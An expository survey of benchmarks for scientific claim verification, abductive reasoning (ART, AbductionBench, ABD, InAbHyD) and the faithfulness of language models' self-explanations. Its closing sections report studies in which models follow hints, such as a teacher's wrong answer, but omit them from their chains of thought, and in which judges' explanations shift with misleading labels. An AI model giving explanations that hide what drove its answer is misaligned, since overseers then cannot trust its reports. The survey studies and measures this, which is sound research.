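*Fact or Fiction: Verifying Scientific Claims* describes the score of 60.5 without the claim as poor and concludes that a model needs the claim to identify relevant evidence. The claim clearly helps, but 60.5 is 84 per cent of the full selector's score. It is also higher than the 48.4 of a selector that saw the claims but was trained on FEVER. For this task, learning what evidence looks like in a scientific abstract helped more than seeing the claim.

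How SciFact was built probably explains much of this. Papers usually cite an article for its main finding, and abstracts tend to state that finding in recognisable wording. One of the two rationales in the *Clostridium difficile* example begins "Our results indicate that". Negating a claim does not make its evidence harder to guess, because the sentence that supports the original will usually refute the negation.

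A selector that looks for sentences announcing results can choose well, because those sentences often are the evidence. But it would choose the same sentence for almost any claim, so its choice does not show that it compared the sentence with the claim. If the labeller uses that sentence, the sentence is still part of the reason for the label. The sentence scores cannot distinguish this from a choice that depended on the claim.

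Other experiments are more reassuring, because they suggest that the labels are hard to predict from the wording of the claims alone. A model that saw only the claim labelled 44.5 per cent of the development pairs correctly, and one that saw only the abstract reached 53.3 per cent. The best labeller reached 81.9 per cent when given the claim and the human rationale. In FEVER, by contrast, Glockner and colleagues' model apparently depended on the wording of the claims.

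A benchmark could test selectors more strictly by including several claims per abstract, each with different evidence. A selector that ignored the claim would choose the same sentences every time and fail on most of the claims.

### Unmarked evidence and SciFact-Open

The annotators read only the abstracts that each claim's source had cited. If another abstract in the collection contains evidence, a system that finds it loses points. Wadden and colleagues tried to limit this by filling out the collection with abstracts cited elsewhere in the same papers. The researchers who wrote those papers knew this work but had not cited it for the claim, so it was unlikely to contain evidence. This kept the scoring fair but left the collection small and artificial.

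*SciFact-Open* tests systems on 279 of the original test claims and 500,000 abstracts. No one could read every abstract for every claim, so Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) used *pooling*, a method from research on search engines. They took the 250 claim-abstract pairs that each of four systems rated most likely to contain evidence. Annotators checked the 732 pairs left after removing duplicates and found evidence in 251. The original dataset had 209 pairs with evidence for these claims, so the total more than doubled.

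All the systems did much worse on the larger collection. F1 for labels fell from 72.5 to 52.4 for the best system and from 68.2 to 36.4 for VerT5erini, the T5 system. Scores also depend on which systems contributed to the pool, so new systems are at a disadvantage. Without its own nominations, ParagraphJoint's F1 would have been 42.3 instead of 50.3, because some of the evidence it found would have remained unmarked.

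The added evidence was less clear-cut than SciFact's. In 44 per cent of 206 pairs that annotators examined, the claim and the evidence differed in scope. For example, most of the evidence refutes the claim that alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract reports a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence. A label and a highlighted sentence cannot show that a claim holds only for a special case, so Wadden and colleagues suggest that systems also rewrite the claim to match each abstract.

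SciFact-Open does not score rationales, because annotating them would have cost too much. It tests more realistically whether systems can find and label evidence, but it does not test whether they can identify the sentences that justify a label.

### Newer tests of language models

Later work has also concentrated on labels. At a workshop in December 2025, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues presented *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, which tested five language models and 23 college students on 138 claims from fact-checking websites and science news. In one task, participants had to decide whether an abstract supported a claim, refuted it or did neither.

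| Participant | F1 for "supports" | F1 for "refutes" |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The models got these results without worked examples in the prompt. Some other prompts showed how to identify the relevant statement before giving a label, but Curtis and colleagues scored only the labels. The models are all much older than the best ones of late 2026, and most of the students were studying engineering, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models compare with scientists.

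In another task, GPT-4o and the students judged whether the claims were true without seeing an abstract. GPT-4o was right 90 per cent of the time and the students 71 per cent. A model may therefore be able to label a claim from what it learned in training, without using the abstract. Memorised facts cause the same problem for HotpotQA.

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examines what kind of reasoning such labels require. The study used GPT-4o-mini to write out reasoning for about 30,000 examples from nine general claim verification datasets and kept the 24,100 that the model labelled correctly. Most of these only required extracting evidence directly from the text. Few required combining several sentences or reasoning about numbers. The study concludes that high scores mainly reflect the ability to find a relevant passage and recognise that it implies the claim.

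That conclusion fits SciFact, where nearly all rationales are one sentence long. But discarding the examples that GPT-4o-mini got wrong probably removed many of the harder ones, and the model may not have reached its labels by the steps it wrote down.

The study also found that a small verifier's errors on scientific claims came mostly from excessive caution. VeriSci's labeller had a similar weakness in 2020. Wadden and colleagues looked at 44 pairs that it labelled correctly only after extra training on FEVER, and found that without that training it had labelled 36 of them "no info".

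### Claim verification as abduction

In *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2025) call verification deductive if the conclusion follows directly from the evidence, and abductive if the evidence is incomplete and the reader has to choose the most plausible hypothesis. SciFact's rationales are closer to deduction, but the researchers argue that some claims need abduction.

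The RECV benchmark has 1,500 pairs of claims and evidence, with 500 from each of three datasets. VitaminC is based on Wikipedia, CLIMATE-FEVER has claims about climate from the internet, and PHEMEPlus has rumours from social media. None of the pairs come from SciFact. Annotators classified 1,333 pairs as deductive and 167 as abductive.

Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then labelled each claim as supported or refuted by the evidence. In some runs they gave only a label, and in others they first wrote a rationale. The table shows the average percentage of wrong labels for the three models, using the two kinds of prompt that were tested both with and without a rationale.

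| Dataset | Deductive, label only | Deductive, rationale first | Abductive, label only | Abductive, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 11.3 | 9.3 | 30.6 | 33.3 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 10.5 | 14.9 | 31.5 | 46.2 |
| PHEMEPlus | 20.1 | 20.0 | 43.1 | 46.3 |

The models made between two and slightly more than three times as many errors on abductive pairs. Writing a rationale first made little difference on VitaminC and PHEMEPlus, where the abductive results come from only 29 and 36 pairs. On CLIMATE-FEVER, which had 102 abductive pairs, it raised the error rate by 15 points. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at abduction, partly because they give noncommittal answers when evidence is incomplete.

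A model that reasons well could still produce this result if it is cautious. RECV leaves out claims labelled "unverified" and doesn't offer that answer, so a model that finds the evidence insufficient still has to accept or reject the claim. In CLIMATE-FEVER, 88 of the 102 abductive pairs are labelled "supported", so a model that rejects claims whenever the evidence is insufficient would get most of them wrong.

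In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but the evidence only describes seasons on Neptune. The correct label is still "supported", because Pluto is near Neptune and probably resembles it. This looks more like reasoning by analogy, which the paper lists as a separate type, than like abduction, which means finding a hypothesis that explains an observation. Salimi and colleagues cite the RECV study as one example of how differently researchers define abduction. FEVER's annotators followed nearly the opposite policy on evidence. Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled "not enough info" even though Wikipedia calls her Colombian, because she could have two nationalities.

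The classification into deductive and abductive pairs is also uncertain. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report agreement as Bennett's S, which calculates chance agreement as if every label were equally common. For VitaminC, S was 0.75, so annotators gave the same label at most 87.5 per cent of the time. But only 5.8 per cent of those pairs are abductive, and two people who each applied that label at random at that rate would agree 89 per cent of the time. For CLIMATE-FEVER, the corresponding figures are 78 and 68 per cent, so the annotators did only a little better than chance.

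Some of the reference labels may be wrong too. The paper illustrates a failure of deduction with the claim that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and evidence that the university is in Beijing. The reference label is "refuted", but all the models answered "supported". The models seem to be right, since China is a unitary sovereign state in East Asia.

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, who built RECV, also compared the models' written rationales with human ones on 100 pairs from each dataset. The two were similar in meaning, especially for deductive pairs and correct labels. For abductive pairs, the models tended to write firm assertions where the evidence justified only a tentative conclusion. These comparisons measure plausibility, and the researchers advise treating each rationale as "a plausible post-hoc explanation" rather than the specific reason for the model's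 label.

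## ART and its successors: benchmarks in which the explanation is the answer

In ART, a model reads two observations from everyday life and supplies a hypothesis about what happened in between. The benchmark scores this hypothesis and has no separate answer, whereas SciFact and HotpotQA score a label or an answer together with the sentences that justify it. Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues released ART in 2019 and published it at a conference in 2020. They defined two tasks, choosing a hypothesis and writing one, which match the two stages of abduction.

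### Choosing or writing the missing event

In one ART item, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and later the couple spend a relaxing evening on the couch. For the choosing task, the model also gets two candidate explanations. The first is "My wife and I spent the day bicycling at the lake," and in the second, the couple were too busy for any activity.

Candidate 1 is correct. A day off leaves time for a bicycle ride, and people often want a quiet evening after one. Candidate 2 conflicts with the day off.

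For the writing task, the model gets only the two observations. It might write "We went hiking and got home tired", which explains the evening as well as the bicycle ride does.

Guessing scores 50 per cent on the choosing task. In the original tests, the best model scored 68.9 per cent and people scored 91.4. For their April 2026 survey of abduction, Salimi and colleagues gave 500 ART items to eleven models, and GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 tied for first place at 87.2 per cent. That November, some of the same researchers published a larger set of tests, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0 per cent, but on only 50 items. The model got 47 of them right, and people would get about 46 at the rate from the original tests, so models have roughly caught up with people on this task but have not clearly passed them.

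A system can choose well without being able to write an explanation. AbductionBench includes Jev, a commercial decision system from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice with probabilities and generates no text. Jev scored 86.7 per cent on ART.

### Comparing a written hypothesis with a reference

The choosing task is easy to score because each item has one correct candidate. A written hypothesis can't be checked this way, and the simplest way to score it is to count the words it shares with a human-written reference. *ROUGE-L*, a common score of this kind, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Its F1 form is twice the length of that sequence divided by the combined length of the two texts.

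Suppose the reference is the sentence about bicycling, which has 11 words, and two models write these hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Does it explain the evening? | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| We went hiking and got home tired | Yes | 1 | 2/18 = 0.11 |
| My wife and I spent the day arguing at the office | No | 9 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

The good hypothesis shares only the word "and" with the reference. The bad one copies the reference's phrasing, but in it the couple are at work on a holiday and have no reason to relax. *BERTScore* compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, so "hiking" can get some credit for resembling "bicycling", but the score still measures similarity to one particular explanation.

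The alternative is to ask a judge. In the survey, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each model's hypothesis with the human reference and chose the better one. These are some of the results on 300 ART items:

| Model | ROUGE-L (out of 100) | BERTScore | Preferred to the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7 | 55.2 | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.8 | 56.3 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 57.0 | 67.6% |
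| GPT-5.4 | 19.7 | 55.3 | 71.3% |

GPT-5.4 shared the highest preference score, but a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher on ROUGE-L. The mismatch between preference and similarity scores was larger on UNcommonsense, a dataset of unlikely outcomes that need explaining. A model with 3 billion parameters had a slightly higher BERTScore than GPT-5.4 on that dataset (89.0 against 88.4), but the judge preferred its explanations to the crowdworkers' only 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. Similarity to a reference seems nearly useless for ranking current models on this kind of task.

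Judges have problems too, and their scores depend heavily on the question they are asked. AbductionBench also uses a language model as judge, gpt-oss-120b, but asks it whether the hypothesis is equivalent to the reference. A hypothesis that describes a different event can therefore fail even if it is better than the reference. A strict judge would reject the hike, for example, because the reference describes a bicycle ride. Under this rule, the hypotheses that models wrote for ART scored 38.2 per cent on average. Half of the eight language models tested were small, which lowers the average, but the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the difference from the survey's results.

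AbductionBench revised the judge's instructions after reading samples of its decisions, but did not systematically measure how often it was right. The survey's preference scores also depend on a single judge model, which may favour fluent writing. Bhagavatula and colleagues also had people rate the written hypotheses, which avoids this risk but is slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

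### Is writing a hypothesis harder than choosing one?

AbductionBench takes 50 items from each of 27 existing datasets, which cover ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and formal logic. On ART, the average score was 84.5 per cent for choosing an explanation and 38.2 per cent for writing one. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the averages were 82.8 and 47.5 per cent. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one.

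These two comparisons exaggerate the gap, because a guess is right half the time when there are two candidates and almost never when the model has to match a reference. The e-CARE tasks also differ. In one, the model chooses the more likely of two causes, while in the other it receives both the cause and the effect and has to state the general principle that connects them.

The survey has a fairer comparison, based on DDXPlus, a dataset of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. When GPT-5.4 ranked a supplied list of diagnoses, the correct one was in its top three for 98.7 per cent of patients. When it had to name three diagnoses itself, it included the correct one for 63.0 per cent. Both tests check whether the correct diagnosis is among three, so most of the difference should come from removing the list. Some may come from a judge that was strict in matching disease names, and the two tests also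 used different numbers of patients.

Choosing an explanation can be hard too. In one variant of the AbductionBench tasks, a model could select more than one candidate. Allowing several selections lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 27.7 points for Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest Qwen model. A model can pick the single best candidate just by ranking them, but when several may be right, it also has to decide whether each one is good enough.

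Long mysteries are harder than pairs of sentences. True Detective has 191 detective puzzles. People solve 47 per cent of them on average, though the best solvers exceed 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 was the best model in the survey, with 42.9 per cent. On AbductionBench's 50 puzzles, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 73.3 per cent, while Jev, which had done well on ART, scored only 36.0 per cent. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what AI can now do.

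The survey also pooled published results from three earlier studies, including the RECV study of claim verification. Median accuracy was 80 per cent on deductive tasks and 42.5 per cent on abductive ones. But abductive scores varied so widely, from nearly zero upwards, that any overall verdict on models' "abductive ability" is doubtful. The tasks also differed in much more than the type of reasoning.

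### Hypotheses that a program can check

Formal tasks avoid judges and references by making the hypothesis part of a proof. For example, a model might be told that hungry cats meow and that Tom is a cat, then asked to explain why Tom meows. The missing fact is that Tom is hungry. A program can add this fact to the others and test whether "Tom meows" follows.

In the survey, GPT-5.4 found the missing fact in 99.6 per cent of AbductionRules problems, each of which required exactly one. On ProofWriter, it had to list each fact that alone would complete the proof, and it gave the full list only 21.5 per cent of the time. Its F1 there was 61.6, so many of its lists must have been partly right. Even in formal logic, a problem is harder to score when several hypotheses are acceptable.

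A checker can also be too easy to satisfy. If it tests only whether the observation follows, a model could propose "Tom meows" to explain why Tom meows. The proof would be valid even though the hypothesis explains nothing.

### Counting the exceptions

*ABD*, a 2026 benchmark by Batzoglou, makes this weakness explicit. It gives the model a *default*, a rule that holds for every object that isn't an exception. Each problem also includes several small "worlds", most with 9 to 12 objects, in which some objects break the default. The model has to write one formula that defines the exceptions in all the worlds, and a solver checks whether the default holds for every other object.

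For example, take the default that anyone who works with a qualified trainer has a certificate. In a world of ten people, Ana and Carl work with a qualified trainer but have no certificate. Ana, Carl and Dina are the only people who have a deputy.

| Who counts as an exception? | Does the default now hold? | Exceptions | Above the minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | 0 | Not scored |
| Everyone with a deputy | Yes | 3 | 1 |
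| Everybody | Yes | 10 | 8 |

Making everybody an exception always restores consistency, whatever the observations are. Batzoglou therefore also scores the cost of a valid formula, which is the number of exceptions it creates. The *gap* compares this cost with the smallest possible number:

gap = (exceptions under the model's formula − fewest possible exceptions) / number of worlds

The solver can choose exceptions separately in each world to find the fewest possible. A model has to cover all the worlds with one formula, so even the best formula may have a gap above 0. The formulas Batzoglou used to construct the problems have a gap of about 0.5.

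Eleven models attempted 600 problems. Batzoglou also tested each formula on five worlds that the model had not seen. The table shows six of the models. Formula size is the number of symbols in a valid formula, counting each operator, predicate and variable.

| Model | Valid formulas | Gap | Average formula size | Valid on the new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62% |
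| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19% |

The models did not generally use the trivial solution of making everybody an exception, which always produces a valid formula. Only a fifth of GPT-4o's formulas were valid. It was apparently trying to follow the instructions, which asked for few exceptions and a simple formula.

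GPT-5.4 had by far the smallest gap and would rank first by that measure alone. But its formulas were about six times as long as DeepSeek-Reasoner's, and only a quarter worked on the new worlds. It seems to have covered the exceptions case by case instead of finding what they had in common. Across all models, formulas longer than the one used to construct the problem stayed valid on the new worlds 28 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for formulas of the same length or shorter. The new worlds were not especially difficult; Batzoglou had selected only the original ones to defeat simple shortcuts.

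The benchmark has three versions that treat missing information differently. In the first, every fact is given. In the second, some facts are unknown, and a formula is valid if at least one way of filling them in makes the default hold. The third, "skeptical" version requires the default to hold for every way of filling them in. In the first two versions, formulas that stayed valid on new worlds usually created about one more unnecessary exception per world than they had on the original worlds. In the skeptical version, the formulas that stayed valid created almost as few unnecessary exceptions as before, but many others were no longer valid.

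### Rewarding the simplest explanation

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measure simplicity by how much each hypothesis explains rather than by how few exceptions there are. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, has more than 2,000 problems about invented categories, so models cannot rely on facts learned in training. Each problem is based on a tree of categories. In one tree, for example, every rompus and every sarper is a dalpist. A program hides some of the facts and generates observations that the hidden facts would explain.

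In one problem, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy, but a model could also repeat the three observations as hypotheses. *Weak accuracy* accepts both responses because both account for every observation, while *strong accuracy* accepts only the simplest explanation.

The *quality* score lies between these two. For each hypothesis, it counts how many times the proofs of the observations use it. Then:

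quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's response / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation

A response that leaves any observation unexplained has a quality of 0. The proofs use "dalpists are rainy" three times, so answering with that statement gives a quality of 3/3, or 1. A response that repeats the observations instead has a quality of 1/3, or 0.33, because the proofs use each one once.

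In Sun and Saparov's example with real animals, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, including "all rodents are mammals", and the proofs use each one three times. Another response replaces the hypothesis about rodents with one about rats and one about squirrels, and adds the unnecessary "all cats are hairy". The proofs use its five hypotheses ten times in total, an average of 2 compared with 3 for the simplest explanation, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

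To check the quality score, three annotators chose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 problems. The score agreed with the majority choice 79 per cent of the time, and a rule based on length agreed 51 per cent. The annotators had been told to prefer concise hypotheses, so this shows that the score is consistent with their instructions. It is weaker evidence that people would choose the same explanations without those instructions.

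Sun and Saparov tested seven models on 100 problems per setting. With one hidden fact and a single level of categories, every model exceeded 80 per cent on both accuracy scores. When problems had several hidden facts, adding a second level reduced accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 for every model except GPT-4o. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, so the structure of the category tree must have caused much of the difficulty. With four levels, every model still explained all the observations in at least 20 per cent of problems, but the models seldom found the simplest explanation.

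The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better. On shallow trees, their explanations were nearly always valid, but they found the simplest one noticeably less often with every kind of prompt. Common mistakes included repeating observations, reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats") and adding a hypothesis about a subcategory when a broader hypothesis already covered it. Eight worked examples in the prompt helped on deep trees if the examples were equally deep, but simple examples made little difference. Training a small Qwen model on similar problems raised its strong accuracy by 11.0 points on the shallowest trees and 1.5 points on the deepest.

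Both benchmarks reward economical explanations, but they would score a case-by-case explanation differently. InAbHyD would give it a lower quality score because each part explains so little. The same explanation can have an excellent gap in ABD, so Batzoglou also reports formula size and results on new worlds.

Another benchmark from 2025, GEAR, needs no reference answer, so a good hypothesis is not marked down for being one that nobody anticipated. According to Salimi and colleagues, models write several hypotheses as programs, which are scored on whether they fit the observations, how much of the range of possible inputs they make predictions for, and how differently they behave from one another. The method works only for hypotheses that can run as code. A program can also make predictions for many inputs and get them wrong, though GEAR checks the correctness of predictions in a separate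 analysis.

### Changing the hypothesis when evidence arrives

Most of these benchmarks give the model all the evidence at once, but AbductionBench has six datasets that present it in stages. In one of them, AthenaBench, the model has to identify the group behind a cyberattack. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn.

In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only 7 runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and 2 went from correct to wrong. Salimi and colleagues conclude that models stick to the explanation they form from the earliest evidence. That is one possible reason, but some models may have lacked the knowledge of the groups needed to recognise the right one, as the best final score was only 44 per cent. The researchers also turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning,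 which could have made them less likely to change their answers.

In the other five datasets, the model decides what to find out, for example by questioning a simulated patient. A judge rated the first question or action as relevant to the correct answer in 35 per cent of runs. Those runs ended with a correct answer 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the rest. A good first question may lead to the right diagnosis, or a model that already suspects the right diagnosis may ask better questions. In the hardest of these datasets, the model has to find the cause of a fault in a cloud computing system. The best model solved 10 per cent of the cases, and four of the eight models solved none.

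### What a correct hypothesis leaves open

A highlight can mark only words already in the input. The two ART observations mention neither the bicycle ride nor the hike, so no highlight or evidence sentence could express them. Benchmarks like ART test whether a model can supply something missing from the input, and some also test whether it can choose a simple explanation over a complicated one. ERASER, HateXplain, HotpotQA and SciFact test neither ability.

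They do, however, connect a reason to a particular piece of text that an evaluator can delete, which a hypothesis about the world does not. An evaluator could remove one of the two observations and check whether the model still chooses the bicycle ride, but ART's scores do not include this test.

Plausibility also has a different role in ART, where the right answer is the more plausible account of the couple's day. The score doesn't measure why a model chose that account. A model would get full marks for choosing the bicycle ride whether it did so because the ride fits both observations or because it has learned that negative sentences like candidate 2 are usually wrong.

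AbductionBench therefore also examines the reasoning that models write before answering, although it treats this text as another output and not as a record of the model's computation. On the bicycle item, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemma-4-31B both chose correctly and so received the same accuracy score, but their written reasoning differed. Gemma compared each candidate with each observation before choosing, while GPT-5.6-Luna favoured the bicycle ride almost at once and ended with remarks about following instructions.

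Having models write out their reasoning raised some scores and lowered others. It raised the score of Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, from 15.3 to 52.7 per cent on ProofWriter, where the answer depends on a chain of rules. On UniADILR, another formal task, it lowered the score of the slightly larger Gemma-4-E4B from 40.0 to 2.7 per cent. Accuracy tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer, possibly because models write more about harder problems. In their reasoning, three models that the researchers studied closely mentioned more of the evidence before correct answers than before wrong ones (72 per cent against 61) and compared the candidates more thoroughly.

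Sometimes the answer and the reasoning do not seem to match. The researchers describe a murder mystery with two suspects, Homer and Clara, in which Gemini-3.8-Flash gave the correct answer, Clara, after a final step entirely about Homer. They call this a severe disconnect, but that step included the point that nothing placed Homer at the scene, which is a good reason to choose Clara when there are only two suspects.

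Another of their cases is more convincing. In a True Detective puzzle about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote that Justin Tanner, the actual murderer, was a likely suspect. It then answered that the murderer was another customer, Ed Puckett, without having made a case against him. The published reasoning reads like a summary, so the step that led to Puckett may have been in text that the researchers did not see, or the model may never have put it into words.

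## Explanations and citations that language models give for their own answers

A language model that labels the Spielberg review positive can also write a reason for the label, such as that the reviewer admired the acting. An explanation that a language model generates for its own output is called a *self-explanation*. ERASER's soft-scoring baselines used a separate method, such as LIME, to find the influential words, whereas in a self-explanation the same model writes both the answer and the reason. The model can write a convincing reason even when its answer is wrong.

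A model may write a *post-hoc* explanation after its answer, which cannot influence that answer. It may instead write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. These steps can influence the answer, but they may not, because the model may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes the first step.

Erasure scores are hard to apply here, partly because many commercial models don't return probabilities. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that deleting words works poorly with large language models. A model may keep its label after an evaluator deletes every word of praise or criticism, or it may refuse to label the remaining text. The answer can also change if a comma is missing or the model is run again.

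Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model can observe its own processing, because it writes explanations the same way it writes any other text. This may go too far, since a language model writes each word using the internal states it computed for earlier words, and those states may still contain some information about how it reached the answer. Only experiments can show whether the model uses that information.

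### Editing the input to change the answer

Kalyvas and colleagues ask a model to explain its answer with a *counterfactual*, a slightly edited input that would have led to a different answer. Their test has three steps:

1. The model labels a text.
2. The same model edits the text as little as possible so that the label would change.
3. The model labels the edited text from scratch.

In one example, a model labels a description of a dull, predictable film negative. It then rewrites the description as "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" and labels the new version positive. Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness as the *flip rate*, the share of texts for which the model's label changes after the rewrite.

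This test could expose the convenient rationale in the Spielberg example without using probabilities. If a model's label depends only on the director's name, changing "superb" to "dreadful" leaves the label positive, so the edit fails.

But an edit can change the label without touching the words that led to the original one. For example, a model could add "overall, a terrible film" to a favourable review. Kalyvas and colleagues also measure how much of the text an edit preserves, but a short addition would score well on that too.

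Their third measure is the share of a model's edits that fall within the human rationales, the words people highlighted. If a model changes five words and annotators had highlighted three of them, the score is 0.60. In the film reviews, even the complete human rationales cover only about a fifth of the text, so random edits would score about 0.2 at most.

The study tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on ERASER's film reviews and a yes-or-no version of e-SNLI. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, with results averaged over three kinds of prompt.

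| Task and model family | Flip rate: smallest | Flip rate: largest | Match with people: smallest | Match with people: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Llama-3 | 0.042 | 0.893 | 0.334 | 0.500 |
| Films, Qwen-2.5 | 0.124 | 0.873 | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3 | 0.198 | 0.885 | 0.257 | 0.505 |
| e-SNLI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.514 | 0.936 | 0.341 | 0.498 |

The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the match with human rationales rose by about 3 points. The flip rate can't keep rising at that pace, since the largest models already change their own labels about 90 per cent of the time. Some of the increase may also come from larger models being better at classification rather than at explanation. The smallest Llama model changed its label for only 3 to 6 per cent of the film reviews, and a model that gave nearly every review the same label would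 score that low however good its edits were.

More faithful models also edited more of the words that people had highlighted. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness and plausibility need separate tests, because they did not claim that the two are unrelated. Larger models may rely on the same words as people when they classify a review, in which case a faithful explanation will also be plausible. The study compared averages for whole models and did not test whether a model's successful edits matched human rationales better than its failed ones.

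Both scores are still necessary because a prompt can improve one without improving the other. With one prompt, the model had to list the words responsible for its label and then edit only those. Compared with the plain prompt, this raised the average match with human rationales from 0.40 to 0.46, while the average flip rate barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63. For the two largest Qwen models, the match improved but the flip rate fell by 2 to 11 points. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations less faithful, but on average that holds only against a prompt that kept the labelling and editing in one conversation, which had a flip rate of 0.65.

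### Hints that change the answer

Evaluators can also test a self-explanation by adding a cue that should not affect the answer. An evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the evaluator checks whether its explanation mentions the teacher.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple summarise the best-known results in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often relied on cues in the prompt but left them out of their chains of thought. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Hints clearly influenced these models' answers too, but the models seldom mentioned them.

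Reasoning models may still explain their answers more faithfully than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one set of exam questions and tested only hints about what a user believed.

Most hint tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by mentioning every hint, whether or not it had any effect. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a score that also covers the other cases. It is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

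correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of influential insertions that appear in the explanations and b the number that don't, while c and d are the same counts for insertions without influence. Suppose a hint changes 50 of 100 answers, and the hint appears in 30 of the explanations for those answers and in 10 of the other 50. Then a = 30, b = 20, c = 10 and d = 40, so the correlation is 1,000/2,449, or about 0.41.

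On hints about what the user or another person believed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.06, so whether these models mentioned a hint was almost unrelated to whether it had changed their answers.

### What a missing hint shows

An explanation is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer. If the hint was a teacher's opinion, for example, a reader who sees only arguments about the question can't tell that the model would have answered differently without it. This matters most when someone uses the explanation to look for improper influences.

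The stated reasons may still have played a part in the answer, even though the model left out the hint. The hint may have directed the model to option C, where it then found the arguments it reported. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even so, an explanation should probably mention a factor that changed the answer.

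An answer may also change for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, because models are sensitive to small changes in wording and can vary between runs. Cheah and colleagues removed random variation by making the model choose its most likely output each time, but this does not remove the sensitivity to wording.

It can be hard to decide whether an explanation mentions a cue. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 had to judge whether a description of a model posing as a soccer player implies that "A model is smilingly doing a shoot". It answered "yes" when the sentence left out the word "smilingly" and "maybe" when it was included. Its explanation was that the description never mentions smiling, which is a good account of what the word changed. The automatic check still recorded no mention of the word, apparently because it did not recognise "smiling" as a form of "smilingly".

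Mentioning a hint doesn't always mean that the model used it to reach its answer. The model may bring up the hint only at the end of its chain of thought, to compare it with an answer it has already reached. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* therefore uses a language model to judge mentions instead of searching for keywords.

Cues can also influence the explanation while the answer stays the same. Tapwal and colleagues studied language models as judges that compare two summaries and explain their preference. The judges saw the same two summaries with labels correctly showing who wrote each one, with those labels swapped, with an uninformative badge, or with no label. Misleading and uninformative labels substantially shifted the judges' explanations. The effect was smaller when judges first had to write notes with quoted evidence and could not change those notes before scoring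 the summaries.

Different faithfulness tests may not agree about which models explain themselves best. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared three tests on six Gemma-2 models. Their own test uses *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on the original question and save its internal states.
2. Change a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again.
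3. Copy one saved state into the second run and measure how far the original output recovers.

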